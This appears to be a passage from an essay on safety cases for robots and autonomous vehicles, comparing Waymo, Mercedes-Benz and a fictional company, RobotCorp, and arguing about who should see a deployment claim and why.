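Britain has long used safety cases for nuclear sites, so they are a natural place to look for a complete claim about one real site. The RAIN Autonomy and Verification Working Group has published a template safety case for robots in nuclear environments. An operator could use it to plan an argument, but would have to supply the actual robot, site and owner. Another project, at the University of York, built a testbed for AI and robotics in the nuclear sector, which can help engineers practise assurance but isn't a working site.

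Complete public cases for robots at working nuclear sites or hospitals appear to be rare.

### How the claims compare

The next table grades what each claim offers to a member of the public. The column for Mercedes-Benz covers only the headline result.

| | Brochure sentence (invented) | Waymo's crash record | Waymo's safety-case papers | Mercedes-Benz result | RobotCorp draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
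| What someone measured | Conformity with an unnamed standard | Crashes per million miles | Readiness on twelve criteria; results unpublished | Share of tasks completed | Nothing yet |
| Comparison | The standard | Human drivers in the same areas | Internal targets and human benchmarks | None | A limit of 1 in 10,000 |
| Configuration and site | Absent | Partial: names cities, combines software versions | Partial: each release has both, but details are private | Partial: model family and type of site | Partial: exact software, no single site |
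| Assumptions | Absent | Partial: those behind the statistics | Partial: general method only | Absent | Present |
| Residual risk | Absent | Partial: a past average | Absent: no targets or results | Absent | Partial: a limit without support |
| Evidence and argument | Absent | Present, for the comparison with humans | Partial: approach without results | Partial: evidence of task success | Partial: argument, little evidence |
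| Owner | Absent | Absent | Partial: a Safety Board | Absent | Partial: owner of a funding decision |
| Conditions of validity | Absent | Absent | Partial: kinds of limit, not their values | Absent | Present |

No named party has accepted a stated residual risk in any of the claims. The claim from RobotCorp, a fictional company, is the most complete, although the company has no robots and almost no evidence. A claim can therefore have the right form without being believable. Waymo publishes no complete claim, but an insurer would find its crash record, which covers hundreds of millions of miles, far more useful than RobotCorp's draft.

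### What may exist in private

A company may have parts of a deployment claim that it has not published. Waymo's 2025 paper describes reports on every criterion, limits on mileage, and targets that the company sets before each evaluation. Waymo probably has most of a deployment claim for each release, and might only need to combine the parts in one document.

Less is known about the Mercedes-Benz lines. EU law requires employers to assess risks to their workers, so a factory that lets a humanoid work near its staff should have a risk assessment. That assessment might name an owner for the remaining risk and set conditions, or it might be a short form completed just before the trial. RobotCorp doesn't exist, so there is nothing more to find about it.

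Outsiders can't tell a company that keeps a good claim private from one that has never written a claim. A company that can't publish its claim could let an independent assessor read it and state publicly which of the six parts it contains. This would show that somebody has estimated the risk and accepted it, though not that the risk is acceptable.

### Reasons to keep a claim private

Operators have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, such as a list of unrepaired software flaws or of prompts that make a robot ignore its limits. But the operator of aisle 7 can publish the risk, its owner and the conditions without such a list, as in the claim above.

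Liability is a more common worry. If the robot breaks a picker's arm, a lawyer could quote the estimate of 0.05 strikes a year as proof that the company expected injuries. Keeping the figure private may not help much, because courts can often order companies to hand over internal documents. It would be worse if the company avoided estimating the risk so that it had nothing to hand over.

A company that publishes more than its rivals makes itself easier to criticise. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the American road safety institute IIHS, covers 159 crashes of self-driving cars that were serious enough for a police report, 89 of which involved Waymo's cars. Mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers couldn't calculate crash rates for the companies involved in the other 70. Someone who saw only the counts might think Waymo was the most dangerous. If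 every company had to publish its mileage, none would be at a disadvantage for doing so.

Trade secrets can justify keeping test data and designs private. A competitor might save months of work by copying the integrator's 6,000 staged stops, but would gain very little from knowing the operations director's name or the permitted number of crossings.

In its paper, Waymo gives a different reason for leaving out its targets: industry and regulators first need to agree on which measures to use. A premature number could mislead people, especially if companies define a crash differently. But Waymo could publish its own target with its definition, as it already does for its crash rates. Outsiders could then judge the target while the industry negotiates a common one.

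### Who should see it

The case for disclosure is strongest for the people the machine might hurt. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* notes that they may have had no part in operating a system or giving it authority, and that they need separate ways to receive notice, object and obtain a remedy. The operator could post the claim at both ends of aisle 7, with a phone number for anyone who sees that an assumption is false. The cleaners should also get a copy, because they work for another company and the claim is valid only if someone parks the robot while they are there.

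Customers further down the supply chain need disclosure as well. RobotCorp's team tried to reuse Google DeepMind's safety case for the model behind the coding agent, but found that it didn't fit because it covered Google's internal use and relied on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't receive with the model. Outside reviewers had also interpreted "severe harm" in the case as losses above $1 billion, 100 times RobotCorp's limit. The team recommends that AI developers supply a safety case for the model as a component, including its conditions of use and the known ways it fails. The buyer of a robot needs the same information about the model that controls it.

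Regulators can see more than the public because they can protect confidential material. They also need to hear about changes. In a January 2026 filing, Waymo cites a California rule that a company should submit an updated passenger safety plan before making a change that would materially affect the existing plan. Under a similar rule for deployment claims, the regulator would learn that a claim's conditions were about to change and could ask for the new evidence before they did.

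Researchers can check a company's figures only if it publishes the underlying data. Waymo lets anyone download its mileage and a list of its crashes, with the identifiers that link each one to a federal report. Publishing the method before the results also helps, because a company that has already described how it will judge safety can't easily change the test after a bad result. Favarò and colleagues gave this as a reason for their 2023 paper.

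How much the public needs to know depends on who can come near the machine. The operator can give the claim for aisle 7 to everyone who enters the aisle. A pedestrian who crosses in front of a driverless taxi has no employer to pass the claim on, so the claim for a machine on public streets should be published.
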